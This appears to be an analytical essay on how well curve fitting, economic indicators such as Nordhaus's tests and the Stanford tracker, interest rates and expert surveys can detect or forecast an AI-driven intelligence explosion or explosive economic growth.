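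In *Crashes as Critical Points*, Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette tested how early this method would have found the crash of October 1987. They started with data up to about 1985, added roughly two months at a time, and refitted the curve at each step. The results were inconclusive until about a year before the crash. In four of the last five steps, one of the fits came within a few weeks of the true date, but even the full data gave several candidate dates, and most were too late. For the crash of 1929, the fits consistently gave the right date only from about four months ahead. Johansen and colleagues expected the dates to be late, because in their theory a crash can happen at any time before the critical time.

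Feigenbaum, in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, found that the swings before the 1987 crash were not statistically significant without the final year of data. His best fit to the shortened data put the crash in June 1986, 16 months too early. Defenders of the method replied in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that he had discarded the most relevant data. Feigenbaum answered in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* that researchers in the field commonly drop the last points themselves, sometimes several months' worth. The defenders are right that the last year of data is the most informative about the critical time, but a forecaster in 1986 could not have used data from 1987.

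The date is uncertain partly because of the equation. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, showed that changing the critical time a good deal hardly worsens the fit if the other parameters are adjusted to compensate. A small change in the data can therefore move the date a long way, and adding a single data point sometimes changes whether the method detects a bubble.

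They also tested the method on 1,000 artificial price series, made from the correct equation plus noise like that in Hong Kong's market before the 1987 crash. The average of the estimates reached the right date about 60 trading days in advance. But a real market provides only one series, and the estimates from single series had a standard deviation of about half the time remaining. With 100 days to go, a 95% range would run from today to 200 days from now. The error scales with the time remaining, as in Li and colleagues' model, but here it comes from noise in the data instead of chance in the process.

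Even on the day the Shanghai market peaked in June 2015, a fit to the previous 180 days gave two dates, 18 June and 7 July, whose errors differed by only about 1%. *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* (2016) uses this case to argue for forecasting an interval instead of a single date.

The method has some reported successes. According to *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction* (2009), Sornette and colleagues predicted the ends of two Chinese bubbles in advance. *A case study of speculative financial bubbles* found that the critical times for five South African stocks hardly changed when the data started earlier or later. But *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law mode* (2010) infers that earlier fits had moved the starting point for four of eight Hong Kong crashes, in two cases for no clear reason. Without a complete list of forecasts, including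 failures, it is hard to tell how strongly the successes support the method.

Volcanologists use a similar method, in which the rate of earthquakes goes to infinity at the moment of eruption. They have mostly applied it in retrospect, according to *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* (2018). In the tests in *Probabilistic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method using a stochastic differential equation* (2018), the uncertainty of one version ranged from 473 days down to nine, and another version tended to be right only when the eruption was close. For the Campi Flegrei volcano near Naples, *First application of the failure forecast method* (2020) gives a probability of failure within ten years that ranges from 0.2% to 64%, depending on which series of ground movements is used.

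One good forecast doesn't prove that a method works. Scientists forecast the 2015 eruption of Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano off Oregon, seven months ahead by extrapolating the swelling of the seafloor to the level at which the volcano had erupted before. Chadwick, Nooner and colleagues (2021), in *Axial Seamount*, then forecast the next eruption for 2022–2026. In 2024 William Chadwick narrowed this to before the end of 2025, but the swelling slowed, and his slides (Chadwick, 2026) moved the deadline to the end of 2026. His method doesn't fit a singularity, so dates from simple extrapolation can also move a lot. Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025), in *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, are now testing singularity fits on the same volcano in real time. By November 2026 they were still waiting for an eruption before publishing their sealed forecasts.

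AI data will probably be harder to fit than stock prices. The swings help to locate the critical time, and Johansen and colleagues concede that, without the swings, the curve is very hard to distinguish from an exponential over a few years of noisy data. Li and colleagues' model has similar swings, but if each discovery doubles capability, the swings' relative size is about 3 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, far too small to observe.

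### When the equation is wrong

The ranges so far assume that the equation is right. The same problem arises in climate science, where *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* gives a 95% range of 2037 to 2109 for the collapse of the currents that carry warm water north through the Atlantic. The paper states that this range holds only if the model is approximately correct, and that the real uncertainty is larger.

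*Predicting tipping points* (2026) objects that studies of this kind assume a system collapses because its stable state disappears as conditions slowly change. A random shock or a faster change in conditions could tip the system while that state still exists.

For AI, the equation could fail because capability has a ceiling or because the feedback has a fixed delay, and either would prevent the blow-up. A forecaster who thinks there is an even chance that the equation holds all the way to infinity should give a 90% range only a 45% chance of containing the date.

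### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Detecting acceleration is easier than dating a blow-up, since it requires only evidence that discoveries are coming faster. Li and colleagues calculate how soon an observer could detect acceleration under very favourable conditions. The observer sees exactly when every discovery arrives, knows the initial rate, and has to decide only whether discoveries keep arriving at that rate or each one speeds up the next by a known factor. The observer decides once, after a fixed number of discoveries, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

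| Each discovery multiplies capability by | Discoveries needed | Average time until the decision | Share of expected time left | 90% range for time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 months | 60% | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 months | 33% | 4.4–6.9 months |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 months | 9% | 0.9–2.8 months |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | 1% | 0.1–0.6 months |

If each discovery doubles capability, the observer needs nine discoveries to decide whether progress is accelerating, because a few short waits between them could easily be luck. By then capability has risen 512-fold and progress is about eleven times as fast as at the start. If each discovery adds only 1%, the observer can decide when capability has risen less than fourfold and progress is about two-thirds faster than at the start.

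Small discoveries give an earlier signal because the evidence accumulates quickly. The first few waits between discoveries provide almost no evidence, since the two possibilities predict nearly the same rates, but the information in each later wait grows roughly as the square of its place in the sequence. The total information therefore grows as the cube of the number of discoveries. If each discovery speeds up the next by a thousandth as much, the observer needs only about a hundred times as many discoveries for the same amount of evidence.

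A real observer who had only a record of discoveries would do worse. Li and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that an observer who doesn't know the initial rate needs about 59% more discoveries. If each discovery raises the rate by 1%, that would leave about 45% of the expected time instead of 60%. If the speed-up per discovery is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of discoveries is enough. Their calculation doesn't cover acceleration that starts at an unknown time, and an observer who repeats the test after every discovery has more than a 5% chance of raising a false alarm.

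It is also unclear what to count as a discovery. Li and colleagues cite the 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model that OpenAI released in October 2026. The manuscripts formed 372 groups of related results, and a day later the maintainers withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Research that improves AI is no easier to count.

Even correctly detecting acceleration wouldn't establish that a blow-up is coming, because waits can keep shrinking while their sum grows without limit. Li and colleagues stress in their preprint that its dates illustrate theorems and are not forecasts of AI development.

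### Waiting for clear evidence

Waiting for clear evidence of an intelligence explosion before acting works only if a government or company can respond quickly enough. If each discovery doubles capability, a response that starts when the ideal observer decides must take less than about four weeks to have a 95% chance of being ready before the blow-up. Passing a law or building a new monitoring system usually takes much longer. A response that takes a year would be too slow even in the most favourable row of the table, where about ten months remain.

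Li and colleagues calculate when a year-long response would have to start if discoveries double capability. For a 95% chance of being ready in time, it must begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In their illustration, the expected doubling time is already down to 4.5 months at the start, so the chance is only 86%. These calculations treat the blow-up itself as the deadline, but dangerous capabilities could arrive well before it.

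The case for waiting is that early action may prove unnecessary. The illustrative distribution gives a one-in-four chance that no explosion comes, and a long pause in AI research would be a drastic response to a false alarm. This is a good argument against starting with the most drastic measures, but a weak one against preparing them, since drafting rules and agreeing in advance on what would trigger them is much less disruptive than a pause. The trigger could be a measured doubling time, which indicates the remaining time better than a calendar date from a fitted curve does.

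Li and colleagues' limit applies to an observer who knows only when discoveries arrive. Experiments on the research process inside AI companies, like those Cunningham and colleagues suggest, could show whether *r* is above 1 before nine doublings have passed.

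## Signs of an economic singularity in economic data

Governments already publish most of the figures that would reveal an economic singularity, including productivity, investment, prices and the division of income between workers and owners of capital. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) built a set of tests from these figures and concluded that the singularity was not near. He dates a singularity from when output growth exceeds 20% a year, which is lower than the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth.

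### Two routes to faster growth

Cheaper computing doesn't necessarily speed up economic growth, because people still need food and other goods that computing can't replace, and most production also needs labour, energy and materials. In a working paper, Nordhaus (2015) argued that the effect depends on how readily buyers and firms switch to computing as it gets cheaper.

On the demand side, suppose people buy only information and handicrafts. Productivity grows by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, so information gets cheaper relative to handicrafts. Total consumption grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by how much people spend on each. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts then changes each year by about

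(σ − 1) × 10%

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two goods. With a σ of 1.25, information's share of spending rises from 2% to about 2.6% in ten years, which adds only 0.06 percentage points to yearly growth. If this continued for long enough, information would take over and growth would approach 10% a year. With a σ below 1, handicrafts would take over and growth would approach zero. Either way growth has a limit, so shifts in demand can't produce an explosion by themselves.

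Nordhaus's supply-side argument starts from a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and economics. Simon believed that computers would be able to do anything people can, but that productivity would not rise much faster. He assumed that capital's share of income would stay nearly constant. But if firms can easily replace workers with information capital, such as computers and software, that share rises toward 100%. Output then depends almost entirely on machines that the economy itself produces and that keep improving, so growth speeds up without limit.

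In Nordhaus's simulation, information capital improves by 10% a year, the workforce is constant and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%, and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also soar, although workers' share of income keeps falling. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, points out that the rate of innovation never changes in this model. Steady improvement in machines that easily replace workers is therefore enough to produce the model's accelerating growth, without an intelligence explosion.

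### What Nordhaus found

The two versions of the paper use slightly different tests. The published version drops the tests based on wages and the prices of capital goods, and adds a test of the elasticity of substitution and a check for unmeasured productivity. All the data are from the United States and end between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of a singularity | What the data showed | Result | Extrapolated date |
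|---|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods that get cheaper | It shifted slightly away from them after 1929 | Failed | – |
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Unclear | – |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Averaged 1.3% a year from 1949, with no speed-up | Failed | – |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost 0.5 points a year from 2000 | Passed | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
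| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Failed | – |
| Capital rises relative to output | Fell slowly from 1960 | Failed | – |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Rose slowly from 1960 | Passed | More than a century away |
| Wage growth speeds up | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Failed | – |
| Productivity rises unseen by the statistics | No broad rise outside information technology | Failed | – |

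The demand test uses 89 categories of consumer spending. Between 1929 and 2012, categories whose relative price fell tended to lose spending, so demand was inelastic on average. After 1990 the relation was weakly reversed, though this could easily have been chance. Spending on internet services and information equipment grew as a share of the total while their prices fell, but video equipment's share shrank even though its price fell 11% a year. In a group of well-measured industries, shifts in spending lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

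The date of 2100 comes from extending the rise in capital's share since 2000 until the share reaches 80%. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share in private business rose by only about 0.1 percentage points a year between 1950 and 2023, and at that pace it would take about four centuries to reach 80%. The extrapolated date therefore depends mostly on the year the trend starts from.

A rising capital share is also easy to misread. If capital earned 40% of income and its quantity grew by 3% a year, then under Nordhaus's other assumptions its share would rise by about 0.6 points a year, only slightly faster than it actually rose after 2000. But output per worker would already be growing by about 5% a year, several times faster than it actually grew. Together, the two tests are much stronger evidence against his model than the capital share alone is for it.

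Capital's share can also rise for other reasons. Nordhaus's measure includes everything except employees' pay, so it covers depreciation, housing and part of self-employment income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats the economist Matthew Rognlie's warning that much of the measured rise comes from housing and from firms charging higher markups. AI's contribution so far is probably small. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites an estimate by Minniti and colleagues that AI may have lowered labour's share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points, from a baseline of 52%.

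Information capital passed its test mainly because of software and research. Software's share of private capital rose from almost nothing in 1960 to 1.6% in 2012, while the share of information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012.

The test for unmeasured productivity matters because many people in Silicon Valley think official figures miss the value of free apps and better phones. In the working paper, Nordhaus put households' purchases of information technology at about 2.5% of GDP. He calculated that underestimating their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year, which he considered an upper bound, would hide 0.025 points of growth in the whole economy. The correct product is 0.25 points, ten times as much. Missing that much growth would be a serious error in an economy whose productivity grows by 1.3% a year, but it would still be far too small to conceal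 explosive growth.

### The indicators in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates these tests every month. It keeps three of the published six and adds others, including interest rates and energy use. On 1 July 2026 its twelve indicators stood as follows:

| Evidence for a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
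| Mild | Information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; electricity generation; real interest rates |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of output per hour and of total factor productivity; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; primary energy use |

Total factor productivity growth is the output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. None of the three growth measures had departed from its recent level, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

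An indicator can be rated as strong evidence without any acceleration. For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, usually from 1997, and then simulate what would happen if the trend had gone flat in 2010. The indicator counts as strong evidence if its latest value is above 95% of the simulated ones, and as mild evidence if it is above 80%. A share that keeps rising at its old pace can therefore get the top rating. The lab intends this, because it regards the persistence of such trends as evidence. For both indicators rated strong, it notes only that the historical upward trend continues. Even if every trend had gone flat in 2010, about two or three of twelve indicators would be rated mild or strong by chance.

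The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output, because it thinks the ratio could move in either direction. Firms might build data centres before getting much output from them, which would raise the ratio, but once machines do most of the work, each unit of capital should produce more, which would lower it. In Nordhaus's own model, the ratio also stops rising just as growth takes off, because output is proportional to quality-adjusted capital when capital earns nearly all income.

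The supply-chain measures estimate what share of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting all of the product's suppliers. A share of 100% would mean that machines make the product, the machines that make it, and everything those machines need. The measures could reveal robots building robots in one part of the economy even if slow growth in sectors such as nursing and teaching kept total GDP growth ordinary. For electronics, the share was flat or slightly falling.

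### Data centres and productivity

Much of the visible change in 2026 is in investment. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. In 2022, the leading builders of AI infrastructure spent about $155 billion.

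Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if nobody ever uses it. If the companies spent all the extra $380 billion in the United States, that spending would equal a little over 1% of American GDP. If they then kept spending at the new level, it would add nothing to the next year's growth, because growth depends on the change in spending. The spending leads to a lasting rise in productivity only if the finished computers help people produce more.

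AI spending's contribution to growth is also hard to measure. *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* (Ovide, 2026) reports that some economists credited AI spending with half or more of American growth in 2025, while others found almost no effect. They disagree mainly about imports. If a company buys $60 billion of foreign chips for a $100 billion project, statisticians count $100 billion as investment and subtract $60 billion as imports, so the project adds $40 billion to GDP. An economist who looks only at investment would credit the project with the full $100 billion.

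A boom in data centre construction could by itself produce most of the mild ratings in the Stanford table. Companies would buy more information equipment, power stations would generate more electricity, and heavy borrowing could push up interest rates, whether or not the data centres paid for themselves. Yet information equipment's share of business equipment had only returned to its early-2000s level.

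Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued in February that a productivity revival was under way and that the economy was moving from experiments with AI to "structural utility", in an article that Fortune (2026) describes. He had found a small group of heavy users whose AI agents completed whole workflows in hours instead of weeks. But five months later, his lab's tracker rated productivity growth neutral. Both assessments can be right, since a few firms can change a great deal before the national average moves.

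Low use of AI helps to explain the average. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that Americans used generative AI in 4.1% of their work hours in late 2024 and 5.7% in mid-2025. If workers had produced twice as much in those hours, output per hour across the economy would have been about 6% higher, a large but one-time gain. Use has probably grown since, especially the use of agents that work without a person present, which a survey of workers' hours would miss.

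Output growth over a longer period doesn't look unusual either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* finds that after 2000 American growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. Kurzweil himself acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. If technology were causing net job losses, output per hour should have been rising markedly.

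### Why the spending share matters

John Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, thinks that whether an economic singularity happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing. When the price of computing falls by 1%, spending on it grows if people buy over 1% more and shrinks if they buy less than 1% more. For decades the elasticity has been so close to 1 that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant.

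Small differences in the elasticity have large effects when prices fall a long way. The table starts from a share of 4%, near the top of the range that Jones reports for the United States since 1985, and applies Nordhaus's two-good formula to a thousandfold fall in the relative price of computing:

| Elasticity of substitution | Computing's share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 2% |
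| 1 | 4% |
| 1.1 | 8% |
| 1.25 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 57% |

The share also determines how much buyers gain from further progress. If computing gets 10% cheaper in a year, buyers save about 0.4% of their budgets when computing is 4% of spending, and 5.7% when it is 57%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same price drop soon saves them almost nothing.

In 2005 Quiggin could download shelves of books in minutes, but the book he was reviewing, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, took six weeks to reach him from its American publisher, as it would have in his great-grandfather's time. Where digital technology could take over an activity completely, the change was enormous. In the original version of the essay, Quiggin (2005) estimates that the rate of technical progress in digital communications jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5% a year to about 70%. A few years of such growth throughout the economy would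 make most economic calculations irrelevant, but transport and much else hardly sped up.

The companies building data centres need the price elasticity of demand for computing to be well above 1, because their revenue has to grow even as the price of computing falls. Quiggin now finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave many others largely unaffected. In that case, society would still benefit a great deal, but most of the money invested in data centres would be lost. He cites a chart by the investor Paul Kedrosky that shows spending on tokens flattening, but adds that nobody can tell for sure.

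A few months of token spending are weak evidence about the long run. People first used electricity mostly for lighting, and the larger uses took decades to develop. If AI agents could do whole jobs, firms could likewise buy them with money now spent on wages, which is much more than firms spend on software. The elasticity could then rise well above its historical value, and past spending shares would do little to predict the change.

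### What interest rates can reveal

Productivity and spending figures measure what has already happened, whereas long-term interest rates also depend on what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab credits Chow and colleagues (2025) with formalising this argument. More productive machines should also raise rates, because firms will pay more to borrow if each extra machine earns more.

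In the standard textbook formula, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) on a safe loan is

*r*<sub>safe</sub> = ρ + θ*g*

where *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ is people's impatience, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With an impatience of 1% a year, a θ of 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone knew that growth would be 2% for five years and 30% for the next five, the ten-year rate would be 17%.

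Expecting a catastrophe also raises interest rates. People who expect to die before a loan is repaid have no reason to lend, so each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds roughly one percentage point to the interest rate. High interest rates therefore don't show whether investors expect rapid growth or a catastrophe.

Rates rise much less when investors are unsure. If investors give the explosion in this example a 10% chance, the ten-year rate rises only from 3% to about 3.8%. A safe bond pays the same whether or not the explosion happens, but its owner values the payment far more if it doesn't, so the bond's price depends mostly on the future without one. A 10% chance of extinction within the decade would raise the rate to about 4.1%. An even chance of an explosion would raise it to 7.7%. Ten-year rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think an explosion within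 a few years is likely, but not that they dismiss the possibility.

The Stanford tracker uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. An earlier edition rated this yield neutral, and by July 2026 the rating had changed to mild. Both ratings came with the same note, that rates were elevated but not decisively outside their historical range.

Attributing even that small change to AI would be a mistake, because government borrowing, ageing populations, central banks and the cost of financing data centres also move real rates. Fear of AI could even lower them if workers who expect to lose their jobs save more. The formula also treats everyone as one average person, but the gains from an explosion might go to a small group, with most savers expecting little.

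Investors may also be wrong. In most markets, someone who knows better can profit from other people's mistakes, and their trades correct the price. An investor who expects an explosion in growth can bet that interest rates will rise, but the bet pays off in time to be useful only if other investors change their minds before the explosion. Otherwise the money arrives when the investor is either already rich or dead, and has little use for it. This weakens the usual reason to trust a market price, especially for an event that no investor has experienced.

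Corporate investment also reflects expectations. Wachter and Wachter estimate that justifying the spending planned through 2027 would take a boom that raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. They then allow a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years. They assume that companies are investing sensibly, so we can't use their calculation to judge whether companies are overbuilding. A 2.7-fold rise also needn't mean explosive growth, since in a sector that made up 3% of the economy, it would add about 5% to total output at the old prices.

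### How much warning the tests could give

The ordinary growth of productivity in mid-2026 is strong evidence against an explosion already under way in the American economy, but much weaker evidence against one that would begin only after machines could do nearly everything. If the historical pattern in Jones and Tonetti's simulation continued, no one could tell from productivity figures for about 75 years whether machines would eventually take over every task.

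The elasticity test has a similar weakness. The model by Farboodi and colleagues can explode without a high elasticity because a machine that has learned a task completely replaces the worker at that task, and the number of such tasks grows over time. An elasticity estimated today reflects the tasks machines can do now, so it would be a poor guide after a rapid advance in AI.

A commenter in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted the tests as evidence against a singularity soon, but thought they rely on a fairly short stretch of data and strong assumptions about how technology changes an economy. On economic grounds alone, the commenter would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but not close to zero. Davidson similarly concluded that economic extrapolation gives no good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century.

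Nordhaus hoped that his tests could serve as an early warning. They would if machines replaced workers gradually, as in his simulation, where capital's share climbs for decades before growth reaches 20%. If people instead stayed essential until machines learned the last few tasks, productivity and wages could look normal until shortly before the explosion. Interest rates might rise earlier, but only if investors expected the explosion.

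## Why forecasts of AI-driven growth differ so widely

Productivity growth was still ordinary in mid-2026, so current data can't show how fast an economy with much better AI would grow. Published forecasts range from a gain too small to notice to an economy that doubles every year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen of them, mostly by economists, from March 2023 to September 2025. Their estimates of extra growth run from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year.

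People at AI companies tend to give forecasts near the top of that range. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could bring 30% a year or more. Both figures appear in OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a short notice of a September 2026 essay by the economists Moll and Imas. Elon Musk predicted in December 2025 that double-digit growth would come within 12 to 18 months and thought triple-digit growth possible in about five years, according to NDTV Profit's *Triple-Digit US GDP Growth In 5 Years* (2025). By September 2026, his guess for the following year was 4%, "maybe even more", according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*. In October, Jack Clark of Anthropic said that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030.

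| Who and when | Quantity | Period | Figure | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, April 2024 | Extra US productivity growth | 10 years | 0.07 points a year | AI profitably takes over 4.6% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, September 2025 | Extra US productivity growth | To 2035 | 0.15 points a year | No new products |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | Extra US productivity growth | 10 years | 1.5 points a year | Widespread adoption |
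| Musk, September 2026 | US GDP growth | 2027 | About 4% | None |
| Moll and Imas, September 2026 | GDP growth in advanced economies | 10–15 years | Double digits "extremely unlikely" | None |
| Clark, October 2026 | US GDP | 2030 | $44 trillion, or about 8% a year | AI does nearly all knowledge work |
| Amodei, cited in 2026 | GDP growth | Not given | 10–15% a year | "Could" |
| Korinek and Suh, March 2024 | GDP growth | Within 20 years | 18% a year | AI learns to do every task |
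| Epoch AI's GATE model, March 2025 | World output growth | By 2035 | 30% a year | Default settings |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | GDP growth | The decade ahead | 30% a year or more | "Could" |
| Musk, December 2025 | US GDP growth | About 5 years | 100% a year or more | "Possible" |

The smallest of these figures include only what AI adds to growth, while the largest are for total growth. Some are predictions, and others are what a model produces under stated assumptions. The Epoch model's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

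Vague wording also widens the range of forecasts. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which OODA Loop interprets as growth of 100% a year. But the quoted phrase doesn't include a doubling time, and two doublings in a decade would require growth of only about 15% a year.

### Clark's $44 trillion

Clark gave his figure in a lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank and conceded that it "sounds very outlandish", according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026). The figure comes from a model by Anthropic's economists. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* states that all the model's amounts are in 2025 prices, so the figure is adjusted for inflation. With inflation of 2% a year, GDP in 2030 prices would be about $49 trillion.

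American GDP would have to grow by about 8% a year from $30.5 trillion in 2025 to reach the model's exact figure of $44.4 trillion in 2030. If it grows by an ordinary 2% in 2026, growth over the remaining four years would have to average more than 9%.

The model also has two milder scenarios. If AI matters about as much as the internet did, GDP grows about 2.3% a year and reaches $34.1 trillion. If AI can do half of all knowledge work but firms use it for only part of that, GDP grows about 3.5% a year and reaches $36.3 trillion. In the extreme scenario, AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, firms adopt them very quickly, and growth reaches 15% a year. Financial Express notes that the $44.4 trillion figure isn't a prediction. A prediction would require a probability for each of the three scenarios.

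In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is about a third higher than it would be without AI. A gain of that size from automating knowledge work is within the range given by Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula, in which free and unlimited cognitive work yields a gain of 19% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3 and 50% if it is 0.5. The speed is outlandish, because firms would have to reorganise most office work within about four years.

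### How a small forecast comes about

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, got the smallest figure in the table by multiplying a few numbers. He assumed that 20% of American tasks are exposed to AI and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI lowers labour costs on these tasks by 27%. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so the total saving is about 15%. Multiplying 15% by 4.6% gives a gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

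In a similar calculation in 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy. This gives a gain of 18%, which is 25 times Acemoglu's result. Their gain per task is about twice as large as his, but it applies to 13 times as much of the economy. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's method but chose inputs based on their own reading of the evidence. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his.

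Forecasters disagree partly about how much work AI can profitably do within a decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the low estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4. These estimates may be reasonable for the economic effects of those models, but as forecasts for the 2030s they assume that AI hardly improves.

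Even with better inputs, Acemoglu's method couldn't produce a forecast of explosive growth, because it includes no feedback from higher output to investment or research. If AI took over every task at the same 15% saving, output would rise by about 15% in total, or 1.4% a year for a decade.

That omission matters if AI helps people invent things. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only until everyone had it. Output per hour then stayed higher but stopped growing faster. They consider AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question. In one version of the 2023 calculation by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, faster innovation adds a lasting percentage point to growth, and output nearly doubles in 20 years instead of rising by a third.

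### The same questions for four groups

Most of these forecasters made different assumptions about AI, so we can't tell from their figures whether they disagree about the technology or about the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separated these two kinds of disagreement by asking everyone the same questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public.

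Economists estimated how likely three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 were. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

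The table shows each group's median forecast for yearly growth in American GDP, first with all possibilities considered and then assuming rapid progress:

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
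| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For 2025–29, the economists' median growth forecast was 2.0% with slow AI progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* argues that economists and technologists mostly stop disagreeing when both have to make forecasts. That is true of these groups for the next few years, but by the late 2040s the AI experts expect rapid AI progress to produce growth almost two percentage points higher than the economists expect, and the median AI expert puts a 10% chance on growth above 9.3%.

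The survey's sample may not represent the most confident technologists. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and their final sample includes 121. Only two of the 69 economists came from their pool of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues also suspect that the historical figures shown in the survey anchored people's answers, which would have pulled the forecasts toward past growth.

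### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

Cunningham had concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing up the variance, a measure of spread, in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% |
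| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% |

Most of the spread is uncertainty that each economist admits to. Of the part that comes from disagreement, 98% concerns AI's economic effect.

Some of that may be disagreement about AI, because two people who imagined "rapid progress" could have had different AI capabilities in mind. Karger and colleagues also had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so disagreement over which of those is more likely counts as disagreement about economics. Judging by the medians, correcting this would move only one or two percentage points between the categories.

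A more important reason for the 0.3% figure is that these economists expect rapid AI progress to make little difference to growth. A quarter of them give rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter give it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% changes the overall forecast by about 0.1 points. If it meant 30% growth, the same move would add more than 3.5 points. Views about the speed of AI progress therefore have little effect on growth forecasts only among people who think very capable AI has modest effects.

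Cunningham's explanation fits the forecasts he collected better, since the low ones assume something like present AI and the highest assume machines that can do everything. But it can't explain why economists who were told to assume rapid progress still expected growth of only 3.3%. The word "most" in the scenario may be part of the reason, because in a weak-links economy growth explodes only when machines can do every essential task.

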